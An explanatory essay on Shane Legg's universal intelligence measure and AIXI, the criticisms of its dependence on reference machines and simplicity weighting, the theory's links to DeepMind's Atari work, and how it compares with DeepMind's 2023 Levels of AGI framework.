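# Shane Legg, DeepMind and the definition of artificial general intelligence

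## How did Legg's 2008 thesis define intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, but researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. Shane Legg, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, has offered two quite different ones. The first comes from his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which he wrote in Lugano, Switzerland, under the supervision of Marcus Hutter. Legg complained that books and papers on AI rarely defined intelligence. He wanted a definition, written as an equation, that would cover people, dogs, robots and disembodied programs.

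### The informal definition

Legg collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they shared. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with an environment or a problem. Most tie intelligence to success, which implies a goal. Many also stress learning and adapting, which matter only if the individual does not know its environment in advance. He condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

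Legg deliberately left efficiency and resemblance to humans out of his definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think it smarter for having a smaller brain. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, which gives it a reason to fake typing errors and slow arithmetic. Legg also decided against a relative score like IQ, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group would change with every advance in technology.

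### Agents, environments and rewards

To make his definition mathematical, Legg used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An agent is a system that acts. An environment is whatever returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, after each action. The agent can use the whole history of these exchanges to pick its next action. Rewards replace explanations of the goal. You can't tell a dog what trick you want, but you can feed it when it gets the trick right, and the same method works for a machine that has no language.

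One of his examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best plan is to guess 1 every round. A player who doesn't know whether the coins are fair has to work that out from the results.

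### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

Asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, most people expect 9. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also fits these four numbers, and it gives 33 next. People prefer 9 because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the most likely. To use this principle in an equation, Legg needed a measure of simplicity.

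Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A program that prints 1s forever is very short, while Legg estimates that one that prints the digits of π is at least ten times as long. Switching to another reference machine changes any object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because each universal computer can simulate the others with a translator program of fixed length. However, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because a very short candidate program may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever produce the object.

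In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this idea of simplicity into a method of prediction. Solomonoff induction covers every computable hypothesis about where a sequence comes from. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, so every extra bit halves the weight. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the data well, and the next prediction is the weighted average of all their predictions.

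In theory, the method predicts very well. Solomonoff proved that if the true source μ has computable probabilities, the method's expected squared errors, added up over an infinite sequence, never exceed (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ). For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, that total is at most about 35. However, the method is incomputable, like the complexity measure it relies on.

### AIXI

In the late 1990s Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, to agents that act. An agent that already knows its environment can find the action with the greatest expected reward by considering every possible future, weighting the environment's possible replies by their probabilities, and assuming that it will itself choose the best action at each later step. Hutter replaced the known environment with a Solomonoff-style mixture of all computable environments, each with weight 2^(−K). The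 result is AIXI, an ideal agent that starts with no specific knowledge of its environment.

Hutter proved that if at least one agent can learn to behave optimally in every environment of a class, the version of AIXI for that class will learn to do so too. In chapter 3 Legg worked out which classes allow such learning, including classification tasks, repeated games and "bandit" problems, where the agent keeps choosing among slot-machine arms with unknown odds.

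This guarantee is about the long run, and there is no general guarantee about how quickly an agent learns. Suppose one of N buttons gives a reward every time and the others never do. Specifying the right button takes only about log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for a million buttons, but an agent that has to find it by pressing will need hundreds of thousands of tries on average. Some environments don't allow learning at all. Legg repeats Hutter's example of two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward and the other to none, where AIXI can only guess which to take and can't go back.

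AIXI is also not the best agent in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which you would not want AIXI to drive because agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth will do better here.

### The formula

With these parts in place, Legg could write his informal definition as an equation, the universal intelligence measure:

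Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Υ(π) is the agent's score, which later writers also call its Legg-Hutter intelligence.

Legg requires environments to be computable because otherwise nobody could run an agent in them on a computer. They can still involve chance, since a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss, though not its outcome. He caps total reward so that he doesn't have to decide how much an agent should value early reward over late reward. The set of environments already includes every such preference.

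Legg gave some environments more weight than others because equal weights across infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. He followed Occam's razor, so simpler environments count for more. He also wanted to reward sensible bets over luck. In his "dumb luck game", a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one, and "Yes" wins the money. Any intelligent player has settled on "Yes" by the 13th note, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A very unintelligent player might say "No" and live. Averaging over many environments keeps an unusual case like this from determining who counts as intelligent.

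The weight of each environment depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. An environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is easy, but it still gets a small weight if it is very complex.

AIXI, adjusted for the cap on total reward, has the highest possible score because the formula adds up expected reward over a mixture of environments, and AIXI maximises expected reward over that same mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves more generally that an agent has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence exactly when it is optimal for the mixture used in the score, and treats this match as unsurprising. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the definition is good.

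### How the formula ranks agents

A better check is whether the formula ranks simpler agents sensibly. In chapter 4, Legg places an agent that acts at random at the bottom, at least among agents that are not trying to fail. Above it is a basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. This learner can't handle an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, because it doesn't remember its last action. An agent that keeps track of the last two rounds can, so it ranks higher.

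An agent that plans ahead can earn more reward. In another example, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing in round k gives nothing, but sliding down in the next round gives 2^(−k−1). Climbing and then sliding earns about five times as much as resting twice, so an agent that looks two rewards ahead will climb, while one that looks only at its next reward will stay at the bottom.

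Deep Blue, IBM's specialised chess computer, does superbly in one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight in Legg's measure, and badly almost everywhere else. Legg ranked it below the basic learner, and even below an agent that can only learn to predict 0000… and 1111…. He admitted that this was counterintuitive but accepted it, and concluded that by this measure AI had gone backwards as it turned to narrow systems. He was unsure how high people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so he thought a person might not score so far above some learning algorithms.

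### What a computable agent can achieve

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because K is incomputable. Legg offered the formula as a definition rather than a test. He compared it to defining a random sequence as one with no regularity, even though any real test can look for only some regularities. For a practical test, he suggested generating environment programs at random, running the agent in each, and combining the results according to program length.

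AIXI is incomputable too, so a real program can only approximate it. In Chapter 5, Legg shows a limit on how well a program can do at prediction, which every agent needs to anticipate rewards. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of what it predicts, so the predictor gets every bit wrong. The program for this sequence is just the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. This rules out a short, all-purpose learning algorithm of that power, even with unlimited time and memory.

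Legg also showed that for any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a value of n beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor has this power, although such predictors exist. If it could, a short program could search through all the proofs, find one and print the predictor, which would make the predictor simple after all. He put the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine. He concluded that past some point, work on very general algorithms has to become mainly experimental.

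### The choice of reference machine

Another difficulty is that the formula depends on the reference machine, which more computing power would not change. A made-up case with only three environments illustrates this dependence.

| Environment | Complexity, machine 1 | Weight | Complexity, machine 2 | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.6 |
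| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |

On machine 1 the specialist scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25 and narrowly beats the generalist, which scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244. On machine 2 the generalist still scores about 0.244, but the specialist drops to 1/32, or about 0.031. The agents are unchanged, and no environment's complexity moved by more than three bits, but a three-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of eight. The real sum runs over infinitely many environments, so nobody can write out the full table, but the same reversal can happen there.

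Legg acknowledged that the relative scores of agents can change with the machine, but he expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. He also passed on Peter Dayan's suggestion to let agents keep their memory between test environments, so that a good learner could adapt to the machine's quirks.

Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, later helped to show how large the effect can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) start from any computable policy, or rule for acting, however bad. They then construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it.

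An AIXI that uses this machine is almost certain that it is in that environment. It expects a reward of less than some tiny amount ε if it departs from the rule, so it follows the rule as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. Its observations never change this belief, because the peculiar environment and the normal ones look identical to an agent that follows the rule. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

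If the original machine supplies the weights, the dogmatic AIXI's intelligence score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Changing the measure instead of AIXI can also make AIXI score at most ε while the best agent scores at least 1 − ε. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some choice of machine brings its score within ε of the maximum.

Solomonoff induction doesn't have this problem. A predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it tries, and a dogmatic AIXI may never try any others.

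These results show that bad machines exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would rank Deep Blue above a good learner. Leike and Hutter describe their machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Requiring short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one is not enough, because the translator that runs the standard machine on the dogmatic one needs only about ten bits when ε is 1/1000, and somebody still has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and Legg later used people as his standard of comparison.

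### The objection to weighting by simplicity

Even a perfect choice of machine would not explain why simple environments should count for more. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They note that machine learning has a respectable argument for preferring simple hypotheses, but that argument concerns how well a learner's predictions generalise and does not assume that the truth is simple.

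They also compare the formula with alternatives from decision theory, which has no single best rule for choosing under uncertainty. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the possible situations and maximises the average result, which is the approach used in Υ. Maximin selects the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret selects the option that minimises the largest possible gap between its result and that of the best available choice.

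In the three-environment example, both of the other rules favour the generalist, whichever machine is used. The generalist's worst reward is 0.6, compared with 0 for the specialist, and its largest regret is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the specialist.

But these rules cannot rank agents over the full set of computable environments. One environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst case is 0. And for every agent, some environments give the full reward only after a long sequence of actions that the agent will almost never try, so every agent's maximum regret is as high as it can be. Ranking agents therefore requires either weights on the environments or a smaller set of them. Dominitz and Manski lean towards a smaller set and see intelligence largely as the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, though they concede that "realistic" is hard to define.

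The mathematics only partly justifies Legg's weighting. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so any weights with a finite total must eventually shrink as environments become more complex. That does not explain why the weight should halve with each added bit, or why one moderately simple environment should outrank another.

### Legg's replies to his critics

Most of the objections Legg answered in the thesis were different. Some people told him the idea was obviously wrong. Legg writes that he chased one of them out of a conference centre and down the street to ask why, but never got an explanation. Others said the idea was obviously right and merely restated reinforcement learning. He replied that the combination was new, and that the work lay in showing that the equation deserved to be called intelligence.

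Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and John Searle a man who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding a word. Legg answered philosophical objections like these by arguing that if a system succeeds across a huge range of environments, how it does so is of no practical concern, and that understanding, consciousness and creativity matter only as far as they affect performance. This position is consistent but has a strange consequence. Leike and Hutter prove that a table of what AIXI would do in its first k steps scores as close to AIXI as one likes, if k is large enough.

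Critics also questioned the assumption that the universe is computable. Legg answered that no known law of physics, including quantum theory, is incomputable in the relevant sense. Another objection was that an agent that cannot choose its own goals is only a powerful optimiser. Legg suggested that people may be in the same position, with career ambitions that serve fixed biological drives.

The last objection Legg listed was that the "no free lunch" theorem rules out any universal definition of intelligence. He replied that the theorem assumes every environment is equally likely, while his formula gives more weight to simple ones. His reply is correct, but it relies on the same preference for simplicity that Dominitz and Manski reject.

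## What did the thesis contribute to DeepMind?

Legg finished his thesis in June 2008 and co-founded DeepMind in November 2010. He brought the thesis's central aim, a fully general agent, to the company. The thesis's mathematics is much harder to find in the systems DeepMind later built.

### From Webmind to DeepMind

Legg studied this theory well before he worked with Hutter. He wrote his 1996 master's thesis in Auckland on Solomonoff induction, then became a software engineer and spent some time at Webmind, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Around 2001 he suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, to distinguish machines with broad abilities from programs that do one task. Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, but Legg and Goertzel made it popular among AI researchers. In 2008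 the people who used the term were still a small community, which Legg described as more interested in AIXI than academics were.

In 2003 Legg returned to research and joined Hutter at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano. After his doctorate he took a post at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. There, in 2009, he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had earlier designed video games. They founded DeepMind with the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman.

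DeepMind's founders wanted to build a general-purpose AI that would be useful for almost anything. This ambition fits the thesis but is much older. Legg quotes Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a human can do.

A talk from October 2009 gives a better idea of what Legg was thinking just before DeepMind was founded. The announcement, posted on an events site (estropico, 2009), lists Solomonoff induction, AIXI and a computable approximation of AIXI. It also lists two questions that Legg had discussed in the last chapter of his thesis: whether the brain can teach AI builders anything useful, and whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea.

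### Chapter 7 of the thesis

In chapter 7 Legg argued that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines, a subject he called almost taboo among researchers. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts. Signals travel about four million times faster on a microchip than along a nerve fibre. Legg doubted that evolution, working under such tight limits, had found the most intelligent machine possible.

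He was much less sure how anyone would build one. Scaling down AIXI was the approach closest to his own work, but he had proved that no short program can predict every fairly simple sequence. He therefore suggested trying to predict only sequences that a computer can generate with limited resources, though he did not know how best to define them. He also named artificial neural networks among a dozen techniques that might suddenly advance.

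Another possibility was to simulate the brain. The human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which gives a rough estimate of 10^16 operations per second. The fastest computer in 2008 reached 10^15. Legg also saw signs that one learning mechanism operates across the whole neocortex. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that the visual cortex received sound and the auditory cortex received images, each region learned to process its new input.

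Legg also considered artificial evolution, with candidates selected by their scores on the universal intelligence measure. The candidates would start with trivial problems and move on to harder ones, while still having to solve the old ones. He didn't know whether this would work, because a misleading measure of fitness can make even an easy problem practically unsolvable.

Legg repeated I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Legg thought the result could be a disaster or an age of prosperity. Ethical debate usually lags behind technology, so he wanted serious work to begin while intelligent machines still seemed unlikely. He praised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an AI safety research organisation, and listed Peter Thiel, who later invested in DeepMind, among the speakers at its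 2007 conference.

Legg kept this concern after co-founding DeepMind. He discussed the risks of AI in a public interview in 2011, and by 2017 he was leading DeepMind's safety work. This is good evidence that his own views persisted, but weaker evidence that the chapter persuaded his co-founders, who could have reached the same concern on their own.

### A version of AIXI that runs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng et al., 2009) introduced the first practical agent that directly approximates AIXI. Hutter was a co-author, and the first version appeared more than a year before DeepMind was founded.

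They had to replace both AIXI's method of prediction and its method of planning. Their agent predicts the next bit by combining only models that use recent bits of its history, at most the last 96 in these experiments, and it gives simpler models more weight. It plans by sampling possible futures, often 500 per decision, instead of considering them all, and it concentrates on the more promising ones.

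They tried it on eight small problems. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. For 1 point the agent can listen, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. On average, choosing a door at random loses 45 points and choosing after one report loses 6.5. After two matching reports the agent can expect to gain about 6.7, so it should listen at least twice. The agent had to learn this by trial and error. It came close to the best possible score, but needed about ten seconds of computation per action.

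The agent also came close to the best possible score on the other seven problems, and it matched or beat two rival learning programs on every one of the eight where the researchers could run them. They also tested it on a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, where it could sense only nearby walls and food, and ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

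The approximation lost much of AIXI's ability. AIXI explores whenever the information is worth the lost reward, but Veness and colleagues' agent planned at most 12 steps ahead, so they had to make it try random actions. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg kept working on the theory after he founded DeepMind. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned his formula into a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They argued that without a precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. The paper listed a DeepMind affiliation, though the work was supported by a Swiss research grant.

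As Legg had suggested in his thesis, the test uses randomly generated environment programs. A computer builds each one bit by bit, so a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Short programs therefore appear more often, and a plain average already favours simple environments:

AIQ(π) ≈ (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ)

Here p₁ to p_N are the sampled programs, and V(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π collects in one trial of program pᵢ.

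Legg and Veness wrote the environments in an extended form of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They ran each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

The researchers tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order they expected. The random agent came last, just below one that only tracks the average reward of each action. Next came three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The best of the three used a rule from chapter 6 of Legg's thesis that sets the learning rate automatically. The AIXI approximation came first, but it learned slowly and did less well in shorter trials.

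This result shows that the formula can rank real programs sensibly, at least on one simple reference machine. Small changes to the machine made no important difference, but Legg and Veness admitted that they had only one data point. They also found many environments of about 30 symbols incomprehensible, which makes it hard to say what a high AIQ would mean outside the test. They suggested that a reference machine resembling the real world would help, but would be much harder to build.

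### One agent, many Atari games

Video games were a ready-made set of richer environments. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues at the University of Alberta and a Canadian company turned games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, into a test for general agents. The agent sees the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and receives the change in score as its reward. The researchers wanted varied games by independent designers so that nobody could tailor the test to an algorithm. Veness was a co-author, and the paper's opening paragraph cites Legg's thesis and Hutter's work as formal frameworks for general AI.

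*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), written at DeepMind, used seven of these games. Its neural network takes in the last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and estimates the future reward of each action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that followed the action plus a slightly reduced estimate of the most reward the agent can get from there. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally acts at random. It learns from random samples of its past experience, because consecutive frames are too similar for it to learn much from them.

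| Game | Random play | DeepMind's agent | Expert human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

The researchers used the same network design and learning method for every game, and changed only one timing setting for Space Invaders. The agent beat all earlier methods on six games and the human expert on three. It did worst compared with the human in games that require long-term strategy.

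Testing the agent on several games looks like a small, computable version of Legg's measure, with the games as environments. But the researchers chose the games by hand and did not give simpler ones more weight. They also compared the agent with a person game by game rather than adding the results into one score. Adding raw points would make little sense, since a Pong score can't exceed 21, while the human expert scored 28,010 in Seaquest.

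Legg's weights weaken the resemblance further. An Atari cartridge typically held 2 to 4 kilobytes, or at least 16,000 bits. Even if the shortest program for a game were ten times smaller, its weight in the formula would be about 2^(−1,600). Mastering every Atari game would therefore add almost nothing to an agent's score, just as chess added almost nothing to Deep Blue's. DeepMind's later program Agent57 reached superhuman scores on all 57 games in the standard set, but MIT Technology Review still described it in a headline as not versatile enough.

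### Citations, people and methods

The 2013 paper has 26 references, none of them to Legg or Hutter, and Legg is not an author. In 2015 DeepMind published a larger study, in which an improved agent played 49 games at a level comparable to that of a professional games tester. The study's 33 references include Legg and Hutter's 2007 article on universal intelligence. Legg is a co-author, and the statement of contributions credits him, Hassabis and others with conceiving the problem and the technical framework and managing the project.

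The citation shows only that the team knew the theory, but given his role, Legg probably had some influence on the choice of problem. He also influenced the work through the people involved. Daan Wierstra, who had checked drafts of the thesis, and Alex Graves, whom Legg thanked in it, both co-wrote the 2013 paper, as did David Silver, who had worked on the AIXI approximation. Veness joined the 2015 study. As chief scientist, Legg later supervised recruitment and helped decide where DeepMind should focus its research.

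The methods came mostly from outside the thesis. Mnih and colleagues started from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that had learned by playing against itself two decades earlier, and from advances in deep learning for images and speech. They cropped the game screens to squares because the image-recognition code they reused required it. Unlike AIXI, their agent had no model of its environment and did not plan ahead. It learned directly from images, which the AIXI approximation could not realistically have done.

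AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, planned ahead by sampling possible futures, much like the AIXI approximation. But Go programs already used this technique when Veness and colleagues adopted it, so the similarity does not show that AlphaGo's designers took the technique from AIXI.

Neuroscience was a more visible influence. The 2015 team compared its learning method with dopamine signals in animal brains, and nearly a third of the paper's references concern brains or animal learning. DeepMind researchers concede in their 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* that Universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

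## How do DeepMind's Levels of AGI differ from universal intelligence?

In November 2023, Legg and seven colleagues published *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposes rating AI systems against people instead of an ideal agent. They wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress.

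"Levels of AGI" draws six principles from nine existing definitions, including the Turing test, Gubrud's from 1997 and one by Legg's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. A definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so AGI doesn't have to be conscious. It should cover both how well a system performs and how many kinds of tasks it can handle. It should require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. It should depend on what a system could do, even if legal or safety concerns keep anyone from deploying it. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, a property known as ecological validity. The definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI, not just an endpoint.

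### The levels

The result is a grid, with levels of performance down the side and two columns for breadth, "narrow" and "general".

| Level | Threshold | Narrow example (2023) | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
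| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

These ratings are out of date. When the researchers revised the paper in September 2025, they renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but did not update the ratings.

Legg's thesis ranked Deep Blue below a very simple learning program. "Levels of AGI" places it one level below the top of the narrow column, and getting better at chess could not move it to the general column.

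The rating of the image generator DALL-E 2 shows how hard it is to apply the thresholds consistently. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because it draws better than most people, but did not place it in the next level because it makes mistakes such as drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. However, the Expert threshold refers to skilled adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing.

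A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Morris and colleagues suggest it might also do things no human can do at all, such as communicate with animals.

A separate scale describes how much people leave to the system. It runs from no AI (0) through AI as a tool (1), consultant (2), collaborator (3) and expert (4) to a fully autonomous agent (5). A grammar checker is a tool, while a model that summarises documents on request is a consultant. At the expert level, the AI leads and a person gives feedback or does some subtasks. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less of it, just as some will want to drive themselves when self-driving cars are everywhere. Universal intelligence has no equivalent, because an agent in Legg's framework always chooses its own actions.

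### Why Legg turned to people

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg explained why he had changed his approach. He still thought his thesis had clarified that intelligence means performing well in many different domains. But the formula's reference machine was a free parameter, and he said the choice of machine was unresolved.

Legg argued that since somebody has to choose a reference point, the natural one is human intelligence in a human-like environment. People know what human intelligence is and that it is possible, because it exists. It has changed the world profoundly, and machines that matched it could do the cognitive work in the economy. A reference machine could emphasise the kinds of environments people live in over abstract mathematical ones. Legg also said that the original measure is incomputable.

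Legg had been moving in this direction for some time. In 2011 he and Veness wrote that the measure's dependence on the reference machine was perhaps its most worrying potential problem. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that lists describe compactly, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They imagined a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, but they still considered it a strength that the measure was not centred on humans.

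Legg's argument does not solve the problem, because he chooses human-like environments for their importance to people and nothing in the mathematics picks them out. The argument also combines two separate steps, choosing a reference machine that resembles the human world and comparing the result with human performance. The first step would change the weights in the formula, but the formula would still produce a sum of rewards, and the version of AIXI built on that machine would still score highest.

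Morris and colleagues' Levels of AGI rely on a list of tasks, which somebody still has to write, instead of the reference machine used in universal intelligence. Their definition therefore also leaves open a choice that affects how systems rank. A list full of programming problems would rank systems differently from a list full of social ones, just as two reference machines can rank the same agents differently.

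One advantage is that people can see this choice of tests and argue about it. It is much easier to have an opinion on whether a test of AGI should include understanding a video than on the length of a translator program. Legg also wanted critics to be able to add to the list. He told Patel that once a machine had passed a broad set of tests, people should deliberately look for things that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they tried hard and found none, he would accept that the machine was probably AGI. This makes a badly chosen list less of a problem, but the conclusion still depends on how hard the critics look.

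François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had made a stronger argument for the human yardstick four years earlier. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but bad at finding the longest. He therefore rejected Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and called a human frame of reference necessary, whereas Legg would later call it natural. If Chollet is right, Legg had to choose some human frame of reference. But Chollet also thought it entirely subjective to value one range of tasks over another, so his argument doesn't determine which human tasks should count.

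### Comparing the two definitions

Both definitions are based on capability rather than process, though Morris and colleagues are a little less firm about this than Legg was. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that Morris and colleagues allow that future definitions might include processes if researchers become able to measure them.

Both also treat intelligence as a matter of degree. Universal intelligence combines breadth and depth in one number, whereas the Levels separate them and divide breadth into only two categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

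Legg's measure covers all computable environments and has AIXI as its upper limit, while the Levels compare a system with skilled adults and end once it outperforms all of them. In 2008, Legg objected to relative scores partly because technology would keep changing the comparison group. Restricting the group to humans reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because humans use technology too. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools. For a self-driving car, they think the more informative comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids, a standard that will rise as the aids improve.

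Legg's formula gives more weight to simpler environments, whether or not anyone cares about them. Morris and colleagues want tasks with economic, social or artistic value, but they don't assign weights to them. Legg's formula also doesn't distinguish between physical and mental tasks, since steering a robot is one more exchange of actions, observations and rewards. DeepMind's levels do make that distinction, and a system could reach the highest one without any physical abilities.

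The last difference is that universal intelligence averages performance, while Levels of AGI requires a minimum performance on most tasks. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. An uneven system is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on seven and at the 20th on the other three, so its average is (7 × 99 + 3 × 20) / 10 = 75.3. A steady system is at the 60th percentile on all ten. The uneven system has the higher average, but if a system must meet the threshold on nine tasks in ten, only the steady one is Competent.

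| System | Average percentile | Level if 9 tasks in 10 must pass | Level if 7 in 10 must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 75.3 | Below Competent | Exceptional |
| Steady | 60 | Competent | Competent |

Legg's formula adds up rewards, weighted unequally across environments, so success in some environments can make up for failure in others. The Levels use percentiles instead, and excelling at seven out of ten tasks does not make up for poor performance on the other three.

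Lowering the required share of tasks from nine in ten to seven in ten moves the uneven system from below Competent to Exceptional, with no change in what it can do. Morris and colleagues decline to set the share. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

Morris and colleagues don't compare their levels with universal intelligence. They cite Legg's thesis for a definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. The thesis also contains the universal intelligence measure, but their nine definitions don't include it, perhaps because it defines intelligence in general and sets no threshold for AGI.

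### DeepMind's plan for a test

Neither definition came with a usable test. Legg and Veness built one for universal intelligence three years after Legg's thesis, and Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark for their levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), also co-authored by Legg, sets out a plan for a benchmark.

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The full list of abilities includes motor control as a kind of generation, although the 2023 paper excluded physical tasks from its requirements.

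In testing, the system first attempts a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten results. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

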